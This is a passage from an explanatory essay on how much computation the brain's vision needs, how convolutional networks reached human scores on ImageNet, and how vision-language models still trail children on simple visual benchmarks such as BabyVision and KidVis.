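The researchers started with a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, including its dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. They fed random patterns of signals into the model and trained neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes at each millisecond. As a check, they did the same with a very simple model neuron that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough, and found that a network with a single hidden unit could imitate it.

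The detailed neuron was much harder to imitate. The researchers needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage on new inputs. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the requirement as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the researchers' own institute in Jerusalem, puts it at about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons.

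Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses whose effect depends on the voltage around them. They can give a signal a much larger effect if neighbouring synapses on the same branch are also active. Without these receptors in the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculated what the seven-layer network would cost. It performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of a neuron's activity:

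20 million FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron

2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain

That is 20,000 times the top of the range obtained by counting signals. By this estimate, imitating a single neuron takes twice as much computation as labelling ten photographs a second.

The figure is probably much too high. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledged that a smaller network might do the same job, and *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes one. It keeps a set of internal memories, each fading at its own rate. With a few thousand parameters, it matched a detailed simulation of the same type of neuron at millisecond precision, while the earlier kind of network needed millions. If the model uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it needs roughly 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁸ for the brain.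 This is still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, but about 2,000 times less than the original figure.

The size of the network needed also depends on how exactly it has to imitate the neuron. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result in which Poirazi and Mel needed only two layers to predict a model neuron's average firing rate, rather than each spike. Neuroscientists still disagree about how often the exact timing of spikes matters. Carlsmith guessed that average rates are enough in many situations, but not all.

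Recordings from real neurons support simpler models. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, compared recordings from several brain regions and species with models that treat each input separately, without interactions between inputs. Each model is equivalent to a single artificial neuron, yet the models explained most of the variation in activity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a similar result for a simulation of 230,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. A version without dendrites gave results consistent with one that included about 50,000 detailed neurons.

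But explaining most of the activity may not be enough. Carlsmith pointed out that someone could predict a lot about a conversation, such as its volume and who speaks when, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Human neurons may also be more complicated than the rat neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the dendrites of a modelled human neuron could produce about 25 independent bursts of NMDA activity at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a single standard artificial neuron cannot do.

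Even if a neuron is hard to imitate, the brain may not use all its complexity. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real neuron a task that their network could do, such as reading handwritten digits. Another approach is to build networks from complicated neurons and see how much the complexity helps. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) does this with the leaky-memory model. It makes each neuron more complex while keeping the number of neurons fixed, and also adds neurons while keeping their complexity fixed.

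### What physics and wiring suggest

The figure of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is also close to a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

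If each FLOP erases about eight bits, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If it multiplied numbers the way current chips do, the limit would be about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. These limits don't strictly cap estimates of the brain's computation, because in theory a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. But several experts told Carlsmith that the brain probably needs far less computation than the limits allow.

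Comparisons of how brains and computers move information have produced estimates that differ by at least a factor of 100. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), includes a loose estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the brain communicates no better than a single V100 GPU, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike at a synapse as one step through a network, then used supercomputers' ratio of FLOP/s to steps per second to convert the brain's rate into 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

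After weighing all four methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and put the chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He also stressed that experts have not reached a consensus.

### What today's machines can run

In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is more than the top of the range from counting signals. Nvidia's B200, which AI companies have used widely since 2025, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI. A data centre with 100,000 of them has a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

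| Basis of the whole-brain estimate | FLOP/s | B200 chips needed at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting signals | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 1 (using 0.5% of it) to 50 |
| Visual cortex, middle case | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 1 (using half of it) to 5 |
| Retina networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 5 to 50,000 |
| Leaky-memory model of each neuron | about 10¹⁸ | about 500 |
| Seven-layer network for each neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 1 million |

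A data centre of this size could supply enough computing power for every estimate in the table except the last. For vision alone, one chip provides about 2,000 times the 10¹² FLOP/s in Carlsmith's middle case for classifying pictures as well as a person does.

The PDP-10 was about a million times too slow to match human vision, so Moravec's complaint about computing power was fair in 1976. The computing power available to run models probably doesn't limit machine vision now. Blaming it for a particular failure would depend on the highest estimates of how much computation human vision takes, and those have the weakest support.

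Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic for anyone who wants to copy a brain. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 has a little under 0.2 terabytes of fast memory, so holding the synapses would take about 500 to 5,000 chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths that his large brain simulation needed, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

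Bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory, is another constraint. A B200 reads about 8 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it must do about 250 operations on each byte to run at full speed. A program that fetches a synapse's strength and uses it for only 1 to 100 operations would leave much of the chip idle. EfficientNet-B2 largely avoids both problems because it has only a few million parameters and reuses many of them across a picture. Memory and bandwidth are therefore much bigger obstacles to copying a brain than to building a machine that sees.

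Training compute could still be a limit, even for machines that do not copy the brain. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to label one picture. Suppose the same ratio holds for a system that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each training example is a picture that takes a tenth of a second to process, training needs 10²³ FLOP, which the data centre could finish in under ten minutes at peak speed. If each example is a task that lasts an hour, training would take about seven months. Nobody knows how many examples such a system would need, and one that could learn from fewer examples would take less time to train.

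## What brought machines to human scores in object recognition

While machines learned to recognise objects, training compute and collections of labelled pictures both grew enormously, and researchers found better ways to design and train networks. Object recognition is a good field for separating these causes because many of the old designs, test pictures and compute figures are still available, so researchers can repeat some of the earlier experiments with one factor changed.

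### How a convolutional network works

Most of the systems in this history are convolutional networks, which use detectors to look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Each detector is a grid of numbers called weights, for example five by five. The program lays the grid over a patch of the picture, multiplies each point's brightness by the weight above it, and adds up the 25 products. A high total means the patch resembles the detector's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light.

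The program then slides the detector across the picture and repeats the sum at each position, producing a map of where the pattern occurs. Next, it makes a simple adjustment, such as turning all negative totals into zero. Without this step, several layers could do no more than one. The second layer runs its own detectors over the first layer's maps, so it can respond to combinations such as two edges meeting at a corner. The maps usually get coarser from layer to layer as each number covers a larger area of the picture. The last layers turn the maps into one score per category.

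Training sets the weights by working backwards from each error, a method called backpropagation. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised the method, and Yann LeCun used it to read handwriting after moving to Bell Labs in 1988.

A network needs far fewer weights if it uses the same detectors across the whole picture. The first layer of LeCun's 1989 network had 12 detectors of 25 weights each, 300 in all, and applied each one at 64 positions, which made 768 units. Connecting each unit separately to all 256 points of the picture would have taken 196,608 weights, far too many to set reliably from a few thousand examples.

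### From zip codes to photographs

The 1989 network read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 grayscale images, each 16 by 16 pixels. It trained for three days on a Sun workstation, making 23 passes through the images, and then misread 5.0% of about 2,000 new digits.

Running it on one picture takes about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps, or 128,000 FLOP, and training takes about three times as much:

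128,000 FLOP × 3 × 7,291 pictures × 23 passes ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

At a million operations per second, that would take about 18 hours. A PDP-10 could therefore have trained a digit reader in 1976, perhaps within a few days given its slow multiplication. For digit reading, McCarthy's complaint about missing programs applies to training as well as running.

Recognizing objects in photographs needed far more data and computing power. University of Illinois course slides describe the 1990s as a time of small data sets and fairly slow computers, when other methods did better than neural networks. ImageNet, which appeared in 2009, had 14 million pictures of more than 21,000 concepts. Its yearly competition used about 1.28 million of them, in 1,000 categories.

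In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the competition with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The competition counted an answer as right if the correct category was among a program's five best guesses. A single AlexNet got about 18% of pictures wrong. The winning entry, which averaged the predictions of several networks, got 15.3% wrong, and the runner-up got 26.2% wrong.

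Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which allows a comparison with the digit reader:

| | 1989 network | AlexNet | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,760 | 60 million | about 6,000 times |
| Training pictures | 7,291 | 1.28 million | about 180 times |
| Numbers per picture | 256 | about 150,000 | about 590 times |
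| Training compute | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | about 7 million times |

At its 1989 speed, the Sun workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to train AlexNet, so nobody could have built AlexNet that year, even with the complete design and all the pictures. But besides being larger than LeCun's digit reader, AlexNet used training methods that the earlier network lacked, and the table can't show how much they helped.

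### Rebuilding the 1989 network

Andrej Karpathy tested this in 2022 by rebuilding the digit reader and improving it with ideas from the intervening 33 years. The original pictures seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a larger collection to 16 by 16 pixels and randomly selected as many as the original had used. His copy made slightly fewer errors than the original and trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times as fast as on the Sun workstation.

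Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, keeping the number of training pictures the same:

| Version (each row keeps the earlier changes) | Error on new digits |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% |
| Modern formula for measuring errors during training | 4.38% |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the training pictures by up to one point | 2.19% |
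| Random switching-off of some units during training, and a simpler adjustment between layers | 1.59% |

The modern methods removed about 60% of the errors without making the finished network slower to run, but they nearly quadrupled the training time because the last two changes work only with more passes through the pictures. Training on the Sun would have taken almost 12 days instead of three, which would still have been feasible for a laboratory in 1989.

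More data helped too. With 50,000 pictures and none of the new methods, the error fell to 2.74%, and it fell to 1.25% when the new methods were added. But Karpathy ran the old network through the larger set 100 times, which is about 30 times as much training as in 1989 and would have taken three months on the Sun workstation.

Better methods improved digit recognition more than a sevenfold increase in data did. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Karpathy chose his changes while watching the score on only about 2,000 test digits, and the best versions differ by fewer than ten mistakes. He also ran out of easy improvements. A small vision transformer, a newer design that compares all parts of a picture with one another, did worse than the old convolutional layout at this size. He concluded that further large gains would need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

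### Dividing the credit on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu asked the same question about ImageNet, where a full set of reruns would be very expensive. They collected results for 124 vision models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, its number of training pictures and its year:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + b₁ × (year − 2012) + c₁ × log(training compute)

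D = a₂ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + c₂ × log(training pictures)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the two curves are multiplied, a shortage of either computation or pictures limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is. The terms with the year represent better algorithms, since they measure how much more accurate a later model is with the same computation and pictures.

The credit is hard to divide because the gain from each improvement depends on which others are already in place. Extra computation, for example, may help a 2020 design more than a 2012 one. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore considered all six orders of upgrading algorithms, computation and data, and averaged each factor's contribution across them. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

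| From | To | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a very large transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 was trained on the same 1.28 million pictures as AlexNet, so none of the improvement in the first row came from data. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, and computation and data mattered more later.

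Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over three years, halving every nine months would reduce the computation 16-fold. Halving every 4 months would reduce it about 500-fold, and halving every 25 months would reduce it less than threefold.

An earlier paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), estimated slower progress. It found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so the computation needed halved every 16 months. Hardware became about 11 times as efficient over the same period if it followed Moore's law. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AlexNet's score is too easy a target and hides some of the progress. A single halving time is a rough summary, because in their model it falls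 from about eight months for 60% accuracy to less than one month for 88%. Early designs could hardly reach 88% with any amount of computation.

Newer work mostly studies other kinds of model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that, in many areas of computing, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one scale of ability, then looks for later models that reach an earlier model's level with less training compute.

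The main weakness of the ImageNet estimate is that "algorithms" covers everything that improved with time apart from computation and the number of pictures, including better software for graphics chips and more careful tuning. The estimate also treats the causes as separable, although some algorithms are useful only on a large scale, as Karpathy found with the small transformer, and researchers need computers to discover algorithms, as Moravec complained in 1976. Even so, the estimate would have to be very wrong for either computing power or algorithms to deserve all the credit.

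Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms mostly helped networks make better use of computation. They could not tell whether better algorithms had also helped networks learn from fewer pictures, because their estimate of that effect was compatible with no improvement.

### The person behind the human score

In 2015 several teams announced that their networks had beaten people on ImageNet. The human error rate they had to beat, 5.1%, came from one person, Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford. He practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more, picking up to five of the 1,000 categories for each. *Heroes of Deep Learning*, an interview with Karpathy, calls him the competition's "human benchmark". A second volunteer, who had practised less, labelled 258 pictures and got 12.0% wrong.

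Many of Karpathy's mistakes came mainly from not knowing or not remembering the categories, rather than from poor eyesight. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, which most people can't name, and it is easy to forget that the right category exists in a list of 1,000.

The best network of 2014 had an error of 6.7%. In February 2015 a team at Microsoft reported 4.94%, and by the end of the year its ResNet had reached 3.57%. The 4.94% result is weak evidence that the network beat Karpathy, whose error of 5.1% on 1,500 pictures was about 77 mistakes. A different random set of pictures could easily have moved his figure by a percentage point either way. The ResNet result was clearly better than Karpathy's, but it was still a comparison with one person.

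Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful, year-long comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Many ImageNet pictures show several things but have only one official label, so a person who names the desk instead of the computer on it gets no credit. Five trained people therefore recorded every correct label for 40,000 pictures. The researchers then compared these people's accuracy with that of the best networks on all 1,000 categories.

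Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of pictures gathered in the same way, their lead was 10%. Only the networks did worse on the new pictures, which suggests that some of their skill was specific to the original collection.

These results date parity on ImageNet to about 2020, five years later than the announcements, and even then part of the networks' score came from recognizing dog breeds. Similarly, *Are we done with ImageNet?* used more careful labels and found much smaller gains among recent models than the original labels had shown.

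Better labels later raised the machines' scores as well. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, the best models scored above 97% when any correct label counted, which leaves little room for ImageNet to measure further progress. Nearly half of their remaining "mistakes" turned out to be right, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

### Pictures unlike the training set

A harder test is to change the pictures in ways that were not included in a network's training. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, applied 12 kinds of distortion, including blur, rotation, low contrast and random noise. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then saw a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories such as dog, chair or boat. The researchers collected 82,880 answers and gave three well-known networks the same task.

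Networks did about as well as people when the pictures only lost or changed their colours. People did better on every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a large one for blur, rotation and noise. One network labelled nearly every picture "bottle" when the noise was strong.

The researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, but the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. One network trained on many distortions, including black and white specks, scored only 11% to 14% on a kind of grey noise left out of its training, compared with about 6% for guessing. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The design and computing power were clearly good enough to handle each distortion, so the networks failed because of what they had learned.

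Three years later the gap had narrowed a great deal. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and silhouettes. People averaged 72%, according to figures in Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*.

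| Network | Training pictures | Correct on altered pictures | Agreement with people's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.28 million | 43% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, BiT version | 14 million | 65% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL version | 940 million | 68% | 0.21 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |
| Noisy Student, a much larger network | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |

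The most informative comparison is between three versions of ResNet-50, which have nearly the same design and need about the same computation to run. The version trained on 940 million pictures closed almost three-quarters of the gap between the standard network and people, and most of that gain came with the first 14 million. This is good evidence that training held the standard network back more than the compute used to run it did. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more training compute, though, and the versions also differed in training method.

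The last column measures whether networks and people fail on the same pictures. Suppose a person and a network are each right 70% of the time. By chance alone, both will be right or both wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pictures. If they actually agree in this way on 70%, the score is:

(0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

On a scale of how closely two viewers' errors match, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same pictures. Two people score about 0.43 on average. Noisy Student was more accurate than people, but its errors matched theirs no better than AlexNet's did. Larger training sets made models' errors more like people's on some tests, especially sketches, but not on most.

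People might also have scored higher with more time. The brief glimpse keeps the test close to what a network does in one pass, but it means the test measures only part of human vision.

By 2025, the usual distortions were no longer unfamiliar to networks, which now learned from pictures gathered across the web, where blurred and noisy photographs are common. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that hardly ever occur there. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The study compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and could earn a bonus for good scores.

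The best models matched the best people on three distortions and beat them easily on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of only 19 people somewhat favours the machines. The result is still a large change from 2018, since the models had almost certainly not been trained on these distortions. The models' errors remained unlike people's, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models often used clues in the background.

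### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks recognize objects by shape or texture. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin, and had people and networks assign each picture a single category. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the network AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

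One reason is that networks can score well on ImageNet by using texture. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On these pictures, the same kind of network scored only 10%.

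Training ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised its bias toward shape from 22% to 81%. The network had the same design and was trained on no more pictures than before, so the kind of picture made the difference. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76% to 60%, but training on both sets and finishing with ordinary photographs brought it back to 77%.

Later work has cast doubt on how much the original test shows. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the texture covered the background as well as the object, giving it an unfair share of the picture. People also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people had trouble recognising the textures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.29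 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from pictures at a time, rather than making two kinds conflict. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, so it did not depend on texture alone. But it kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled them, while people kept 76%. The network seems to have relied heavily on small pieces of shape, such as an ear or a wheel, that the cuts destroyed.

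A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%. Most of the improvement came from changing how an old design learned, as with Karpathy's digit reader. But the comparison has its own bias, because the researchers chose most of the pictures from those that a ResNet-50 recognised most confidently.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), using a smaller set of pictures, still finds the preference for texture in standard networks, and finds that adding language to the training moves them towards shape. The preference is weaker in very large networks. According to Wolff and colleagues, one with 22 billion parameters classified pictures by shape 87% of the time.

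Wolff and colleagues also got human-like answers without any new training, by blurring the pictures. They had noticed that Imagen, an image generator that chose shape 99% of the time when researchers used it as a classifier, first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. So they slightly blurred the test pictures they gave to a large version of CLIP. Its preference for shape rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. Its agreement with people's errors rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and its accuracy on altered pictures fell from 78% to 72%, the human average.

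The blur is close to what the eye and the first stages of vision do to a picture shown for 200 milliseconds. Part of the difference in behaviour therefore came from giving networks fine detail that people could not see in so short a time. That detail made the network more accurate than people but also led it to make different mistakes.

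## Simple visual tasks on which models have trailed children

Besides recognising objects, a child can follow one string through a tangle, count a pile of blocks when some hide others, or find the odd shape in a row. The networks that caught up with people on ImageNet could not attempt such tasks because they could only pick a category. Vision-language models, which are large neural networks that take in images and text and answer in text, can attempt them, but in one comparison at the start of 2026 most scored below three-year-olds.

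### BabyVision

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) set out to test visual skills that children develop before or alongside language. They drew up 22 types of task after consulting textbooks for under-12s and standard tests of visual development. They gathered about 4,000 pictures from the internet and threw out any that depended on reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on the answer to each question. The finished test, BabyVision, has 388 questions in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, tracking lines and paths, understanding three-dimensional arrangements, and spotting patterns.

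Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, answered every question and got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. Gemini 3 Pro had done much better on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about pictures, where it scored 92.8%.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
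| Finding the odd shape out | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Counting blocks in a pile | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Finding identical shapes | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Following a line to its end | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, which is not far above guessing. About a third of the questions are multiple choice with four options each, so guessing on those alone would earn about 9% overall.

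The comparison with children was a small pilot. Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from a single school population, had 45 minutes to answer 20 of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that consistently beat the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points, or four questions, below typical six-year-olds. The three-year-olds must therefore have trailed the six-year-olds by even more, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly.

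### Turning a picture into words

A vision-language model usually cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language part of the network processes these lists together with the words of the question. It then generates its reasoning one token at a time before giving an answer.

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they have to reason in words, a problem they call the "verbalization bottleneck". A phrase such as "a red car on a road" conveys most of what matters about a scene, but no phrase captures the exact curve of an edge or which line is which after two lines cross.

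In one example, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described the cup's line as curving down, running along the bottom of the maze and going up to the green bin, but it leads to the blue one. The model had switched lines at a crossing, and it also matched the apple core to the wrong bin. A person would follow the line with their eyes or a finger, without needing to describe it.

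The diagnosis fits the scores only partly. Both leading models did much better on logical patterns, where the rule fits in a sentence, than on mazes and piles of blocks. Most models also scored near zero on tracing curves through crossings. But Gemini, which also reasons in words, got 83.3% on that task, its highest score on any of the 22 task types. The diagnosis also rests mainly on the models' written reasoning, which may not match the computation behind their answers. The detail could also disappear earlier, when the network turns image patches into numbers.

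In the first of two experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did on attempts that ended in a right answer. After about three days of training on eight graphics chips, its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on completing flat patterns nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its average on tracking tasks fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

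The researchers' explanation is that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, which doesn't help it follow a line. That is plausible, but 1,400 puzzles and one small model are a weak test of what training can do. The changes on individual tasks are also unreliable, because task types such as mazes have only about 20 questions each.

In the second experiment, three image generators answered by drawing on the picture, for example by circling the odd shape or tracing a route. All three scored 0% on both lines and mazes, where drawing should have helped most if words were the whole problem. The best of them, Google's NanoBanana-Pro, averaged 18.3% over 280 questions and scored highest, 35.4%, on finding the odd shape. (When people marked one set of its drawings by hand, they accepted 26.8%.) These scores aren't directly comparable with those for written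 answers, because a drawn route had to match the correct one exactly, but they suggest that answering in words wasn't the models' only difficulty.

### Do larger models do better?

If computing power were the main obstacle, larger models should do much better on these tasks. Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of the same model family:

| Qwen3-VL model | Parameters | All questions | Tracking tasks |
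|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4 billion | 14.6% | 14.9% |
| 8B | 8 billion | 13.1% | 10.8% |
| 32B | 32 billion | 17.4% | 8.8% |
| 235B | 235 billion | 22.2% | 16.9% |

Nearly 60 times as many parameters added less than eight points overall and two points on tracking. Longer reasoning also added little. A version of the largest model that did not reason at length before answering scored 19.5%, less than three points below the version that did.

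*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different test. The test has ten tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each, including reading clocks, assembling jigsaws and tracing entwined lines. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 out of 100, compared with 67.33 for GPT-5, the best of 20 models. Tracking was again among the models' weakest skills, and GPT-5 scored 48 on it, compared with 95.78 for the children. Only three children took the test, so their scores show that some children of this age can do the tasks, but not how well the age group does in general.

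Wang and colleagues found that adding parameters did not reliably raise scores in three families of open models, which they call a "Scaling Law Paradox". Qwen3-VL scored 34.31 with 4 billion parameters, 38.58 with 8 billion and 36.27 with 30 billion. InternVL3.5 scored between 30 and 35 at every size from 4 billion to 38 billion. LLaVA-Next's score rose from 23.78 at 8 billion to 30.09 at 72 billion, then stopped improving.

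This is weaker evidence against scale than it looks. Guessing among four options would score 25, so most of these models were close to chance, where a real improvement is hard to detect. Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it does less computation per token than the 8-billion one. The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored far above all the open ones, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of that lead came from size.

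Wang and colleagues suspect that cutting a picture into patches breaks up continuous lines, so that a model jumps to a similar line nearby. That would be a fault in the model's design. They also found that models often answered from what they had learned even when the picture contradicted it. For example, they often counted four legs on a cat with five. This error looks more like a fault of training, since nearly every cat in the training data has four legs.

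### Comparing mistakes as well as scores

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger sample of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The children gave more than 300,000 answers on six tasks: vocabulary, understanding sentences, mathematics, understanding other people's beliefs and feelings, completing a grid of patterns, and mental rotation. In the mental rotation task, a child sees a shape and has to pick its rotated copy over a mirror image.

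The researchers gave the same questions to 22 models, ranging from one with 256 million parameters to commercial systems such as GPT 5.3. Larger models were generally more accurate across the tasks. Models did fairly well on words, sentences and mathematics but worse on patterns. Every model, even the largest, scored at about the level of guessing on mental rotation.

Tan and colleagues also asked whether models and children make the same mistakes. They ran each model at least ten times on every question, with the options in a different order, and compared how its answers and the children's were spread over the options. Their measure is:

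D = Σ d × log(d ÷ m)

Here d is the share of children who chose an option, m is the share of the model's runs that chose it, and the sum covers all the options. D is zero if d and m are equal for every option. Suppose 60% of children choose the right picture, 30% choose one tempting wrong picture, and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that is also right 60% of the time, but spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong pictures, has the same accuracy as the children but a D of about 0.15.

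On the mathematics, sentence and belief tasks, the large models' mistakes were most like those of the more able children, and the smallest models' mistakes were like those of the less able, who were often younger. Increasing a model's size therefore changed its mistakes on these tasks somewhat as growing up changes a child's. There was no such order on the vocabulary and pattern-grid tasks. The questions that were hard for children also differed from those that were hard for models. Children were better at rotating flat shapes than solid ones, while models were better with solid ones. In mathematics, children struggled with fractions, and models had most trouble counting the things in a picture.

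Scale helps with some of what children learn, but it did not improve mental rotation. Tan and colleagues point out that special-purpose vision networks can do mental rotation very well. The cause is therefore more likely to be design or training than a shortage of computing power.

The researchers' set-up may have held some models back. They shrank every picture to 512 by 512 pixels and limited answers to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning. The wording of the instructions strongly affected small models' scores. One model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84% depending on how the task was phrased, which illustrates Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. The same model's mental rotation score varied by only one point.

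### From 50% to 82% in seven months

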